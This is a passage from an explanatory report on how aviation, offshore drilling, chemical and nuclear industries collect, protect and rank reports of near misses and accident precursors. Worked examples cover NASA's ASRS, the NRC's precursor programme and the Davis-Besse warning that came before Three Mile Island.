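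Including the manufacturer is sensible because it may have sold the same valve to a dozen other rigs and can change the design. If it changes the design because of the failure, the operator must tell BSEE about the change too. None of the chemical rules has an equivalent requirement, so a plant that finds a dangerous fault in a standard pump can fix its own pump without telling the supplier.

### SafeOCS

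Many offshore events fall outside these duties. *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data* (Collia and Moreau, 2019) describes the programme that BSEE set up to collect reports of them. (OCS stands for Outer Continental Shelf, the legal name for the seabed under federal waters.) The Bureau of Transportation Statistics, where Collia worked and Moreau was a contractor, runs the programme. The bureau has no power over oil companies, and a confidentiality law keeps the original reports from regulators and courts.

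In 2013, BSEE originally planned for workers to report near misses themselves as they happened. The companies preferred to verify the information and submit it themselves, saying that this would spare individual workers the burden. Verification makes the reports more reliable, and it also lets each company decide what its workers' experiences meant, as United did with its crew's report.

In January 2018, nine companies, including oil companies, rig contractors and service firms, began working with the bureau to decide what a shared database should contain. They could submit events that the law already required them to report, as well as near misses, unsafe conditions, observations, and occasions when a worker stopped a job because it looked dangerous. Each company sent its existing records in its own format. The bureau converted them to common fields and looked for duplicates, since an oil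 company and its drilling contractor could each report the same event. The pilot ended in June 2019, with plans to bring in more companies.

The argument for pooling reports is the same one that applied to United and TWA. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Current Systems for Worker Responses to Unsafe Conditions, Worker Interventions, and Reporting* (2018), Tom Knode, an industry safety director, gave the example of an event that a company dismisses as a one-off. The same thing has happened to ten companies, he said, "and nobody is connecting the dots". Another speaker, the drilling executive Joseph Leimkuhler, thought that such a programme should be compulsory and that the workers who handle the pipe should file the reports.

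SafeOCS has also collected mandatory reports. The National Academies explain that it expanded in 2016 to include the equipment failures that BSEE's new well-control rule required companies to report. In 2023, BSEE amended the rule so that operators report blowout-preventer failures directly to the agency, without SafeOCS as an intermediary. The voluntary part of SafeOCS was separate.

### Offshore Europe and Norway

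The European Union's 2013 directive on offshore safety is broader than Seveso III. Under Regulation 1112/2014, operators use a common form to report about ten kinds of event to their national authority within 10 working days. These include ships on a collision course with a platform, failures of safety-critical devices, and well barriers that need repair, as well as accidents. Operators must report any unintended gas release that ignites, and any release of at least one kilogram even if it doesn't ignite.

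An operator at sea has to report leaks as small as 1 kilogram to its own authority. Under Seveso III, the threshold at which a European government has to report a chemical plant's leak to the Commission is 10 tonnes, ten thousand times larger. Every country uses the same form, so the Commission can also add up the annual figures.

Norway is outside the European Union and has its own reporting rules. Operators must telephone the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority at once about a situation that led to a death, a serious injury or a serious weakening of a safety barrier, or that could have done so in slightly different circumstances. If the situation was less serious or less urgent, they must write to the authority by the next working day.

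Like OSHA's test, this one is open to interpretation, and operators could interpret it in their own favor. But Norway also counts precursors that could lead to a major accident, including gas and oil leaks that don't ignite, well incidents, ships on a collision course and damage to a platform's structure. The authority has published these counts since about 2000 in an annual study of the industry's risk level, known by its Norwegian initials, RNNP. The threshold for leaks is 0.1 kilograms a second.

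The authority weights each kind of event by the number of deaths it would be expected to cause on average, so that a small leak and a drifting tanker don't count equally. It then adds up the weighted events and adjusts the total for the amount of work done offshore. The resulting index of major-accident risk can change even in a year without a major accident.

Norway recorded more than 40 leaks above the threshold in some years soon after 2000. The number fell to about 10 in 2007, then rose to around 15 in each of the next few years, and the industry responded with a project to reduce leaks. The authority could see from these counts that progress had stopped, without waiting for a disaster. A rise from 10 to 15 in one year could easily be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when the higher level lasts.

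### One gas leak in six places

Suppose a seal fails on an outdoor compressor and natural gas escapes at half a kilogram a second. Detectors sound the alarm, and the crew shut down the compressor and stop the leak after ten minutes. By then 300 kilograms have escaped. The wind disperses the gas. Nothing ignites, nobody is hurt, and the repair costs a few thousand dollars.

| Where it happens | Who outside the company must learn of it | When |
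|---|---|---|
| US chemical plant | Nobody, under the OSHA, EPA and CSB rules | No deadline for a report, but the company must start investigating within 48 hours if the leak could reasonably have become a catastrophic release |
| EU chemical plant | Probably nobody, unless the leak counts as a major accident or national law goes further | As soon as practicable, if it is a major accident |
| UK chemical plant | Nobody, but the safety regulator if the compressor had been indoors | Without delay, with a report within 10 days |
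| US platform | BSEE's district manager | Within 15 days, in writing |
| EU platform | The national authority | Within 10 working days |
| Norwegian platform | The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, which also counts the leak in RNNP | At once, or by the next working day if it was less serious |

State and local rules could require the American plant to report the leak to another recipient. A company that follows the petroleum institute's method would also count the leak in Tier 2, so the public would see one more event in a yearly total, without an explanation of why the seal failed.

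If the gas had ignited and put one worker in hospital, the American plant would have had to report to the CSB within eight hours, even if the failed seal, the compressor and the crew's response had all been the same. Both events would give a regulator much the same information for preventing the next fire, but the federal rules would require the plant to report only the one that did harm.

If 50 companies each had one leak like this a year, and one leak in a hundred ignited, a regulator that received every report would see 50 leaks a year and a fire about every two years. It could notice within months that the same seal was failing at several plants. A single company would see one leak a year and a fire about once a century. It could investigate each leak within 48 hours, as OSHA requires, and still reasonably conclude that it had bought a bad seal.

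## Getting people and companies to report

A reporting rule works only if somebody who knows about an event decides to report it. Suppose a mechanic at a chemical plant leaves a fitting loose, smells gas an hour later and tightens it. Nobody else notices. If he reports it, he has to fill in a form and may get a reprimand. The report would mostly benefit people he will never meet, at other plants with similar fittings. If he has reported things before and never heard back, he may reasonably doubt that anyone benefits.

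His employer has similar reasons to keep quiet. A report can bring inspectors, and unless the law keeps it secret, an injured person's lawyer may obtain it. A company that reports conscientiously can also look more dangerous than a competitor that doesn't. So a company may stay silent even if it wants the industry as a whole to share warnings.

### NASA's reporting system

The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975, five months after the TWA crash. The FAA soon decided that people would report more freely to an organisation that couldn't punish them, and arranged for NASA to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened a year later with FAA funding.

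Anyone can file a report about a hazard or an event, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). Pilots file most reports, including about 69% of the 8,846 that NASA received in February 2026. Flight attendants, controllers, mechanics and others sent the rest that month.

The FAA promises not to ask NASA for the reports, and a federal regulation forbids the FAA from using them to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. But the FAA can still act if it learns of a violation from another source, such as an air traffic controller. If the pilot has reported the violation to NASA, the FAA can find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence.

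The immunity has several conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days.

To qualify for immunity, a pilot must file a report within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot became aware of it or should have. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *Time to file a NASA report* explains that the ten days used to be counted strictly from the flight. The FAA relaxed this in 2011, which helps pilots who learn of a mistake only later. A pilot who misses the deadline can still file a report, but gets no immunity.

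Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They combine reports of the same event, choose some for detailed analysis, and may call the reporter with questions. NASA then removes anything that could identify the people involved, returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original report. The system is confidential but not anonymous, because NASA knows who the reporter is for long enough to ask questions. This protection doesn't cover reports of crimes or accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names attached.

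If a report describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, without identifying the reporter. One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for the loop. The FAA replied that it should have the charts corrected by 5 October. At Dulles, nobody had corrected a similar mismatch between pilots and controllers. NASA could not have ordered the FAA to correct the charts, because it has no authority over the organisations it alerts. NASA also publishes a selection of reports in a public database and a monthly newsletter, so pilots at other airlines can learn from them.

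The system received about 400 reports a month at first, and by 2014 it was receiving 90,100 a year. The annual number reached 107,879 in 2019, fell to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and recovered to 106,087 in 2023. The trade publication AIN (2025) gives an average of 11,000 a month for 2025, or 132,000 if that rate held for the full year. By April 2026 NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports, so somebody has to read many routine reports to find the few that call for an alert.

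### Company programmes and just culture

Because NASA hides the airline's name, an airline can't use ASRS to find its own faults. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which dates from the 1990s, fills this gap by letting employees report to both their company and the FAA. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) describes the program.

A committee reviews the reports. It has one member from the company's management, one from the employees' union or group, and one from the FAA. The members try to agree on whether to accept each report and what to do about it. A decision doesn't have to be every member's first choice, but each must find it acceptable. If they can't agree about a possible violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept the report.

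The FAA takes no action against an employee whose report the committee accepts. It used to issue a reprimand, but stopped in October 2015. The committee may ask the employee to take extra training, and drops the report from the programme if the employee doesn't complete the training. It excludes reports of reckless or intentional violations, crime, drug or alcohol use, and deliberate falsification. It may also exclude an employee who repeats a mistake it has already dealt with.

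Reports made under ASAP can also lead to changes at the company. If the committee recommends a new checklist, the company can refuse, but the programme's manager records the reason. The employee who filed the report can ask what happened to it. The FAA advises companies to show their staff what the reports have changed, because people are more likely to trust a programme when they can see results.

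The European Union requires many of the reports that American programmes only encourage, so it has to protect people who have no choice about reporting. Its rules are based on a just culture, in which people are not punished for actions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence and wilful violations are not tolerated.

Articles 15 and 16 of the European Union's Regulation 376/2014 turn this into law. Governments may not bring proceedings over an unintentional violation that they know about only because somebody reported it, unless national criminal law provides otherwise. Nobody may use a report in disciplinary or administrative proceedings against the person who filed it or anyone named in it, and employers may not penalise these people because of it. These protections don't cover wilful misconduct, or a serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound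 failure of professional responsibility.

Each company must also write its own just-culture rules after consulting staff representatives, and regularly tell staff what it has done about reported events. Each country must name a body to which employees can complain about breaches of the protection rules.

Despite these protections, a prosecutor may still be able to bring a criminal case, and an injured passenger can still sue. The regulation defines a reporter as a person rather than a company, so an airline can't count on the same protection as its captains.

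The European ban on proceedings and the American immunity also apply in different situations. The ban applies when the report is the government's only source, so a European captain knows that an honest report won't start a case. The immunity helps an American pilot when the FAA has found out some other way, and the pilot knows that having reported may lead to a milder outcome.

### Evidence on under-reporting

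Researchers can count the events people fail to report only if another source recorded them, so most of the evidence is indirect.

Tamuz studied air safety reporting in the 1980s, when the FAA was installing computers in control centres to detect aircraft flying too close together. She found that the number of reports people sent changed with their incentives, whereas the computers' counts were more reliable. Her 2004 summary doesn't give the size of the change, but it describes what pilots sent to NASA. Some pilots sent a few bare facts about a violation, apparently just to get immunity. Others described a violation in detail and explained how it could have led to an accident. A third group reported dangers that involved no violation, so they gained nothing from the immunity. This suggests that immunity brings in extra reports, and that some people would report without it.

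Until 2008, air traffic controllers could report to NASA but did not have the pilots' immunity, and they sent about 1% of the reports NASA received. The FAA then gave them a programme modelled on ASAP, and within a few years their share was close to 12%. But the programme also let them send NASA a copy of their report by ticking a box, so reporting became easier as well as safer. The increase may not have lasted, since controllers sent only 3% of the reports in February 2026.

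The highest estimate is for collisions between aircraft and wildlife, mostly birds. Dolbeer (2015), cited by Wei and Heim, estimated that 91% of such collisions involving commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting system. Most reports came through one main channel, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff were the only source for 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that the FAA also received from elsewhere.

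Bird strikes are probably among the events most likely to be reported. They often leave a carcass or a dent, several people may notice them, and they are rarely anyone's fault. A pilot who briefly misreads an altitude leaves much less evidence and has more to be embarrassed about, so the reporting rate for those errors is probably lower than the 91% for bird strikes.

For *Surviving the Rigs*, Collinson (1999) interviewed workers on North Sea oil installations. Managers believed they had a strong safety culture, but some workers hid accidents and near misses because they thought reports would count against them in their appraisals. Interviews like these help explain why people don't report, but they can't show what share of events goes unreported.

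A change in the number of reports is also hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which helps smaller operators run ASAP, saw its reports decline during 2025. According to AIN, the foundation considered seasonal effects and safer flying as explanations, but warned that employees might be taking part less.

### When it pays to report

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when a rational violator would confess. Let *p* be the probability that the regulator discovers the violation without a report, *F* the full penalty, and *s* the reduced penalty for those who report. A company that cares only about its expected costs will report if

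*s* ≤ *pF*.

If the full penalty is $1 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, staying silent costs a company $100,000 on average. The company saves $1,000 by reporting itself if the regulator then charges it $99,000, but it will stay silent if the charge is $200,000.

A reduced fine of $99,000 for companies that confess does little to encourage violations. A company that could save $80,000 by skipping a repair would still expect to pay about $100,000 in fines, whether it confesses or risks getting caught. The regulator also saves the money it would have spent catching the companies that confess.

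The penalty isn't the only cost of reporting. If a report also costs the company *k* in staff time, lawsuits and lost business that it would avoid by staying silent, the condition becomes

*s* + *k* ≤ *pF*.

With the same full penalty of $1 million and a *k* of $50,000, the chance of discovery makes a large difference:

| Chance of discovery | Expected penalty for silence | Highest penalty at which reporting pays |
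|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20,000 | None. Reporting costs $30,000 more than silence even with full immunity |
| 10% | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $450,000 |

Immunity is not enough to get people to report when the regulator is unlikely to find out otherwise, so voluntary reporting works better alongside independent detection. Radar records an aircraft's altitude and flight recorders record how the crew flew it, whether or not the pilot files a report. A pilot who has strayed from the assigned altitude knows that the FAA may hear about it, and so has good reason to spend half an hour on a form to protect their licence. Immunity would give a pilot almost no reason to report misreading a checklist if they corrected the mistake before anyone noticed.

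Reports are still useful when a computer detects the incident, because it can record that two aircraft came too close but usually can't show why. If the monitoring also gives the crew a reason to report, the regulator gets their explanation.

Many early signals break no rule, so in the model the full penalty is zero and the company has nothing to confess. A duty to report changes this by making silence a violation. The European Union imposes such a duty on some aviation staff. If they deliberately don't report an event they had to report, and someone else's report of it names them, they lose the protection and face a penalty.

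A regulator could also make up for weak detection by raising the fine for not reporting. In the model, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of discovery. In practice, a small company may be unable to pay a very large fine, and a court may hesitate to impose one for failing to report something that hurt nobody. Better detection also lets the regulator learn about some events that nobody reports.

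### Does immunity shelter wrongdoers?

One objection to immunity is that a careless pilot can file a report and keep flying. Some senior FAA staff disliked the word "immunity" in ASAP for this reason, and the agency now calls it an "enforcement-related incentive".

For individuals, the objection is weaker than it looks. The programmes exclude deliberate and reckless conduct, and the FAA can still investigate using evidence from elsewhere. Around 2010, the FAA estimated that 90% to 95% of ASAP reports concerned events it would not otherwise have known about. If that is roughly right, it could not have punished most of these people anyway. But the estimate comes from the agency that helps run the programme, and nobody can be sure which events would have come to light without the reports.

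The objection is stronger against ASRS than against ASAP. An ASAP committee can send a pilot for retraining and notice if the pilot repeats the mistake. Once NASA has removed the names from ASRS reports, it can't tell whether five similar reports came from five pilots or one. This is a drawback of removing names, but NASA would probably receive fewer reports if it kept them.

Full immunity for companies is harder to defend. A pilot gains nothing by misreading an altitude and may die in a crash, so the threat of a fine adds little deterrence, but a company can make money by neglecting safety. In the example above, the company would have saved $80,000 by skipping a repair, and an expected penalty of about $100,000 was enough to deter it. If it could avoid the penalty by reporting the violation afterwards, it could skip the repair and keep the $80,000.

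The FAA's arrangement for companies is meant to prevent this. The FAA forgoes enforcement if a company detects its own violation, discloses it, and promptly makes sure it won't happen again. The company therefore has to pay for a remedy, but it may still profit overall if it keeps what it saved through the violation. A regulator can prevent that by reducing the fine for companies that report while still recovering whatever they gained from the violation.

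### The incentive not to look

A duty to report can also discourage a company from looking for problems. Kaplow and Shavell's condition assumes that the company already knows about the violation, but often it must first decide whether to look.

Suppose a company has an old compressor with a 50% chance of a hidden fault. An inspection costs $20,000. If it finds the fault, the company must report it, at a cost of $100,000 in penalties and lost production. Inspecting therefore costs $70,000 on average. If the company doesn't inspect and there is a fault, the regulator has a 5% chance of finding it and fining the company $1 million, so the expected fine from not inspecting is $25,000. The company is better off not inspecting unless it thinks the inspection would save it more than $45,000 by preventing accidents. If the law punishes only companies that knew about a fault and hid it, a company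 that doesn't inspect faces no fine, and the savings would have to exceed $70,000.

Deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of an issue or makes a determination about it, as many do in aviation, can add to this problem, because a company that never examines its data may never do either.

People who analyse reports have a similar worry. After an accident, an analyst's file may show that she saw the warning and judged it minor. A prosecutor who knows the outcome may fault that judgement even if it was reasonable at the time. The European Union, in the preamble to its regulation, asks governments not to prosecute analysts at aviation authorities for decisions that were appropriate given what they knew. The request doesn't cover analysts at airlines, who have the same reason to avoid recording their judgements.

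One remedy is to reward companies that look for their own violations. Since 1996, the EPA has waived the punitive part of a fine for companies that find a violation through a systematic audit, report it promptly and fix it. It reduces that part by 75% for companies that meet the other conditions but find the violation without such an audit. The EPA can still recover what the company saved by breaking the rule.

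A regulator can also hold companies responsible for what they should have known. The FAA applies this standard to pilots, whose ten-day deadline for reporting to NASA can start when they should have noticed a violation. But a regulator would find it difficult to prove what a company should have noticed in a large amount of data that nobody examined. A simpler rule would require companies to carry out specific inspections and tests and keep the results. An inspector could then check whether a company did the required work, even if it found nothing to report.

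## Ranking reports by how close they came to disaster

Once people are willing to report, someone has to pick out the few reports that matter. Suppose a regulator receives 10,000 reports, slightly fewer than NASA's aviation system receives in a month, and 10 of them describe precursors to an accident. Analysts skim every report and flag 90% of the precursors, but also 5% of the other reports.

That gives 9 real precursors and about 500 false alarms. Fewer than one in 50 flagged reports is a real precursor, even though the analysts misjudge only about one report in 20.

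If a full review takes one analyst a day, the regulator would need about 24 analysts to finish before the next month's reports arrive. Each would find a real precursor about once every 11 weeks, and might start to expect every report to be a false alarm.

Suppose a second analyst spends half an hour checking each flagged report and is as accurate as the first. About 33 reports then go to full review, and 8 of them are real precursors. The checks and full reviews together take about 65 working days a month rather than 509, so three or four analysts could do the work. But the regulator now misses two of the ten precursors rather than one. The calculation also assumes that the two analysts make different mistakes. If the same alarming wording misleads both, many more than 33 reports will go to full review.

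Reducing false alarms saves the most work. If analysts wrongly flagged 1% of the routine reports instead of 5%, they would pass on about 109 reports instead of 509. Catching all ten precursors would add only one report to that total.

NASA relies mainly on experienced people to do this sorting. Tamuz explains that its analysts, who are retired pilots and air traffic controllers, consider what each event could have led to. When they find a worrying report, they search the database for similar ones, so a report that seemed routine when it arrived can still be useful later.

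### What nuclear plants report

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further and calculates how close an event came to disaster. It learns of events through two rules. The first, 10 CFR 50.72, has long required a plant to telephone the NRC within one to eight hours, depending on urgency. The second, 10 CFR 50.73, requires a written licensee event report within 60 days of discovery. Both have covered any event that "could have prevented fulfillment of a safety function", so a plant may have to report a fault that had no consequences.

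The telephone calls help the NRC decide within days how closely to inspect an event. NRC slides show that its staff proposed eliminating several of them, including the call about a safety function, and planned to send a final rule to the commissioners in February 2026. The proposal did not cover the written reports, which the NRC uses for its ranking. Without a call, the NRC might learn of some events weeks later, although its inspectors at the plant may hear sooner.

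The NRC is also rewriting its broader rules on reactor oversight. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists two sets of changes, with final rules due in February and March 2027.

### The precursor programme

In 1978, a committee reviewing a large study of reactor risk recommended that the NRC apply the same kind of analysis to precursors as they occurred. After a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania the following year, an inquiry urged the NRC and the industry to study operating experience systematically. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains that the agency set up the programme in response.

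For each serious event, analysts estimate the probability that it would have ended in damage to the reactor core, given what had already gone wrong. The NRC calls this the conditional core damage probability, the nuclear version of a conditional accident probability.

Analysts calculate it with an event tree. The tree starts with a disturbance, such as a storm that cuts the plant off from the electricity grid, and splits into two branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. A simplified plant might have two emergency diesel generators, each of which fails one time in 50. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can keep the core cool until power returns, but the pump fails one time in 20.

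| First diesel | Second diesel | Pump | Result | Probability after a power cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Not needed | Core safe | 0.98 |
| Fails | Works | Not needed | Core safe | 0.0196 |
| Fails | Fails | Works | Core safe | 0.00038 |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Core damage | 0.00002 |

An ordinary power cut therefore has a one in 50,000 chance of damaging the core. Now suppose that the storm comes and the first diesel fails, but the second one starts. The analyst treats the first failure as certain, and multiplies the remaining probabilities:

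0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001.

The second diesel generator worked, but it could have failed, so the analyst still gives it a one in 50 chance of failing. The event was 50 times more likely to lead to core damage than an ordinary power cut.

Something similar happened at the Catawba plant in South Carolina in 1996. A transformer shorted out during a storm and the plant lost its outside power. A breaker then failed to connect one of the diesel generators, and operators took nearly two and a half hours to close the breaker. The NRC put the conditional probability of core damage at 0.002.

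Often a plant finds a fault before any storm arrives. Analysts then calculate how much the fault increased the probability of core damage while it lasted, by subtracting the probability without the fault from the probability with it. Suppose the simplified plant loses outside power once in 40 years, and one of its diesels is broken for three months. The chance of a power cut in that time is about 0.00625, and the broken diesel adds 0.00098 to the chance that a power cut damages the core. Multiplying the two gives an increase of about six in a million in the probability of core damage.

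Two modest faults can be much more serious if they overlap, so an analyst who looks at each one separately can miss most of the danger. The NRC gives the example of a diesel generator that fails its monthly test and is found to have been broken since the previous test. For five days of that month, the other diesel was out for maintenance. In the simplified plant, those five days add about 17 in a million to the risk of core damage, while the other 25 days add less than two in a million.

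### Thresholds

The NRC uses "precursor" more narrowly than most people do. An event counts only if its calculated probability is high enough, as NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains. If inspectors have already rated a company's failing by colour, the programme generally uses that colour instead of doing its own calculation.

| Probability of core damage, or increase in it | What the NRC calls it | Inspection colour |
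|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 or more | Significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress | Red |
| One in 10,000 to one in 1,000 | Important precursor | Red |
| One in 100,000 to one in 10,000 | Precursor | Yellow |
| One in a million to one in 100,000 | Precursor | White |
| Less than one in a million | Not a precursor | Green |

To count as a precursor, a disturbance such as an emergency shutdown must be at least as dangerous as permanently losing the plant's normal means of removing heat, or reach a probability of one in a million, whichever is higher. This keeps routine shutdowns out of the count, but it also makes plants harder to compare. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana cut part of its outside power. Analysts calculated a probability of six in a million, which didn't count because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million. Four months later,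 a loss of power at the South Texas plant did count, with a probability of four in a million.

The inspection ratings cover only events in which the company did something wrong, while the precursor programme also covers faults for which no one was to blame and equipment out of service for planned maintenance. Over the decade to 2024, about half of the precursors came from the programme's own analyses rather than inspection findings, so a regulator that ranked only violations would have missed many of those precursors.

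### Recent results

According to *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), plants filed 165 licensee event reports in 2024, and the first screening discarded 141 of them. Reviewers keep a report if it describes certain events, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a key safety system. They can also keep a report of any event that, in their experience, could have damaged the core.

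Analysts then studied the remaining 24 reports more closely and found that eight described precursors. That is one flagged report in three, compared with one in 57 in the example of 10,000 reports. The share was higher because the reporting rules had already kept out most routine events, so at least 5% of the NRC's reports described precursors, rather than 0.1%. The NRC's screeners were not better at rejecting routine reports, since they flagged about 10% of the reports that turned out not to matter, compared with 5% in the example. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2023 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2024) gives similar screening figures for 2023, when 19 of 138 reports went on to further analysis.

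The eight reports produced nine precursors because one broken diesel generator counted against both reactors at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. Inspectors found a tenth, another diesel generator failure, for which the plant had not issued a report.

None of the ten was close to the "significant" threshold. The last event that crossed it was discovered in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had several faults, including damage to the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC put that risk at 0.006. Analysts identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. The NRC (2020) counted two in 2019, a record low.

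Hunter found no significant upward trend over the decade, and took this as evidence that the companies and the NRC were managing risk effectively. But 74 events are too few to show a moderate trend. Even a rise from 29 events in the first five years to 45 in the next five would not have been significant at the usual 5% level in a simple statistical test. Hunter also notes that diesel failures accounted for 16 precursors in three years, matching the highest number on record. That deserves attention even though the ten-year trend in diesel failures wasn't significant.

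### From precursors to an accident rate

A regulator can also add up the probabilities to estimate how often accidents will happen. Suppose a group of reactors runs for a total of 100 reactor-years, about what the US industry accumulates in 13 months. In that time it has four precursors, with conditional probabilities of 0.001, 0.0002, 0.00005 and 0.00001. The estimated accident rate is

(0.001 + 0.0002 + 0.00005 + 0.00001) / 100 = 0.0000126 per reactor-year,

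or about one accident in 79,000 reactor-years.

The regulator would learn much less from counting accidents. If the true rate is *r* per reactor-year, the chance of no accident in 100 reactor-years is about *e*^(−100*r*), which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.03. So 100 reactor-years without an accident would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.03, or one accident in 33 reactor-years. A rate of 0.03 would mean nearly three core-damage accidents a year in the United States.

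The precursor estimate is less precise than it looks. One event supplies 79% of the total, so if its true probability was 0.003 rather than 0.001, the estimated rate would more than double. In the NRC's own annual index, which adds up the risk from precursors, two losses of outside power account for about 65% of the total for 2015 to 2024, and the other 72 precursors account for the rest. The number of precursors is therefore a poor guide to the total risk.

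### Biases in the estimate

Adding up precursors can count the same danger more than once. In 50,000 power cuts, the simplified plant should have about one accident. But analysts would also record the following:

- about 49,000 cuts in which the first diesel worked, with a score of 0.00002 each
- about 980 in which the second diesel saved the plant, with a score of 0.001 each
- about 19 in which only the pump did, with a score of 0.05 each.

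Each group adds up to roughly one accident, so the method predicts nearly three instead of one. It counts the route to core damage again for each safety system along the way. Excluding routine events reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The NRC also avoids some narrower kinds of double counting. For example, when a reactor shuts down while equipment is broken, the NRC can score the shutdown and the broken equipment separately and use the higher score instead of adding them. Double counting matters much less for ranking, because an event that left only the pump working still scores higher than one that left a diesel working as well.

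The scores also depend on the model's assumptions. In the simplified plant, the two diesels fail independently. If they share a tank of bad fuel, the second might fail one time in five after the first has failed, and the event's score would rise from 0.001 to 0.01. An analyst who doesn't know about the fuel will underestimate the risk by a factor of ten, even with correct arithmetic.

The models have left out some hazards. The NRC did not include earthquakes in its analyses of all faulty equipment until 2018, or high winds until 2020. As of 2024, most of its plant models left out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts had to judge those separately. The programme also excludes dangers other than core damage. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* notes that analysts dropped two candidates in fiscal year 2013 for technical reasons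 like this one.

Unreported events make the estimate too low. Plants don't usually file a licensee event report when one of several duplicate safety systems fails, even though that failure could be dangerous if another happened at the same time. Inspectors' reports capture some of these failures. The problem would be worse in a voluntary system, where the number of reports also depends on the incentives to send them. There is no reason to expect these omissions to offset the events that analysts count twice.

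### Europe's simpler scores for aviation

European aviation authorities have to rank many more kinds of event, from bird strikes to confusing charts, and no single event tree covers them all. Since 2023 they have used the European Risk Classification Scheme, which gives each event a letter for how bad the most likely accident would have been, based partly on how many people it could have killed, and a number for how much protection was left between the event and that accident.

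The United crew's early descent towards Dulles in 1974 would rate near the top for severity, because the likely accident was an airliner flying into high ground. Little protection was left, because the crew hadn't noticed their mistake and the controller hadn't corrected it. An analyst could work out both from the crew's report without knowing how often pilots misread a clearance.

The scheme also lets analysts compare very different accidents. The NRC's method considers only core damage, whereas the European scheme can rank a possible collision between two full airliners above a light aircraft running off a runway. But its scores are judgements about relative risk, so converting them to numbers and adding them up does not give an estimate of how many accidents to expect.

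Both methods depend on someone recognising what could have happened. If an analyst accepts United's conclusion that its crew simply misread a clear chart, the event will get a low score under either method.

### Offshore drilling and what the method needs

After BP's Macondo well blew out in 2010, Roger Cooke, Heather Ross and Adam Stern proposed using the NRC's approach for offshore drilling. In *Precursor Analysis for Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling* (2011), they argued that precursor analysis was a promising option, given the information the offshore regulator already collected and 30 years of nuclear experience.

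An event tree for a well could start with a kick, which is a flow of oil or gas into the well from the surrounding rock. The tree would then branch on whether the crew notices the kick in time and whether the blowout preventer seals the well. A kick on a rig with a faulty blowout preventer would score higher than the same kick on a rig with a working one, even if both crews brought the well under control.

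The regulator would need a model of the accident with a believable probability for each step. The NRC has a model of each plant, and a reactor stays in one place for decades. A drilling rig moves from well to well, and the rock, the pressure and the contractors may all change, so a probability that was right for the last well may be wrong for the next. Norway's index of major-accident risk avoids some of this difficulty by giving each type of precursor an average weight, but an average can't show that a particular kick was unusually dangerous.

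To estimate an accident rate, the regulator would also need to know how much drilling took place. Twenty kicks in 100 wells would be more worrying than 20 in 1,000, if the wells were similar. Nuclear regulators can count reactor-years, but an offshore regulator would have to choose between wells, days of drilling and some other measure. A slow, difficult well might look safer if the regulator counted days, because its kicks would be spread over more of them.

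Finally, the reports would have to be comparable, or a company that reports every kick would look worse than one that reports only the most serious ones. The NRC reduces this problem by requiring all plants to follow the same reporting rules and giving each company 30 days to comment on the analysis of its own event.

If an industry can't yet describe the steps that would lead to its worst accident, as may be true of AI, it can't calculate a meaningful conditional probability of that accident. It can still record which protections failed and which remained in each event, and first review the events in which only one remained.

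## Accidents whose warnings were recognised late

The NRC began ranking precursors after the Three Mile Island accident, which itself had a precursor. Eighteen months earlier, a similar reactor had lost cooling water in the same way, and engineers at the company that designed both reactors had worked out how dangerous this was. Their warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Investigators later found similar histories behind accidents in oil refining, offshore drilling and aviation.

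### Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the supply of water to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The water around the core heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and the reactor kept losing water.

Steam forming inside the reactor pushed water up into the tank where the operators measured the level, so the gauge rose while the reactor was emptying. They had been trained not to overfill this tank, so they shut off the emergency pumps. They took about 20 minutes to find the open valve and block it. The reactor was running at only about 9% of full power, and the core survived. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, the shift supervisor, Derivan, later defended the Three Mile Island operators, who made the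 same mistake.

On 1 November 1977 Joe Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, suggested in a memo that the company tell its other customers. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, a colleague in the department responsible for operator training replied that the Davis-Besse operators had done the right thing, since everything had come out fine. In February 1978 a more senior engineer, Bert Dunn, warned in a stronger memo that the same actions at full power could have uncovered the core, and he proposed new instructions on when operators could safely stop the pumps.

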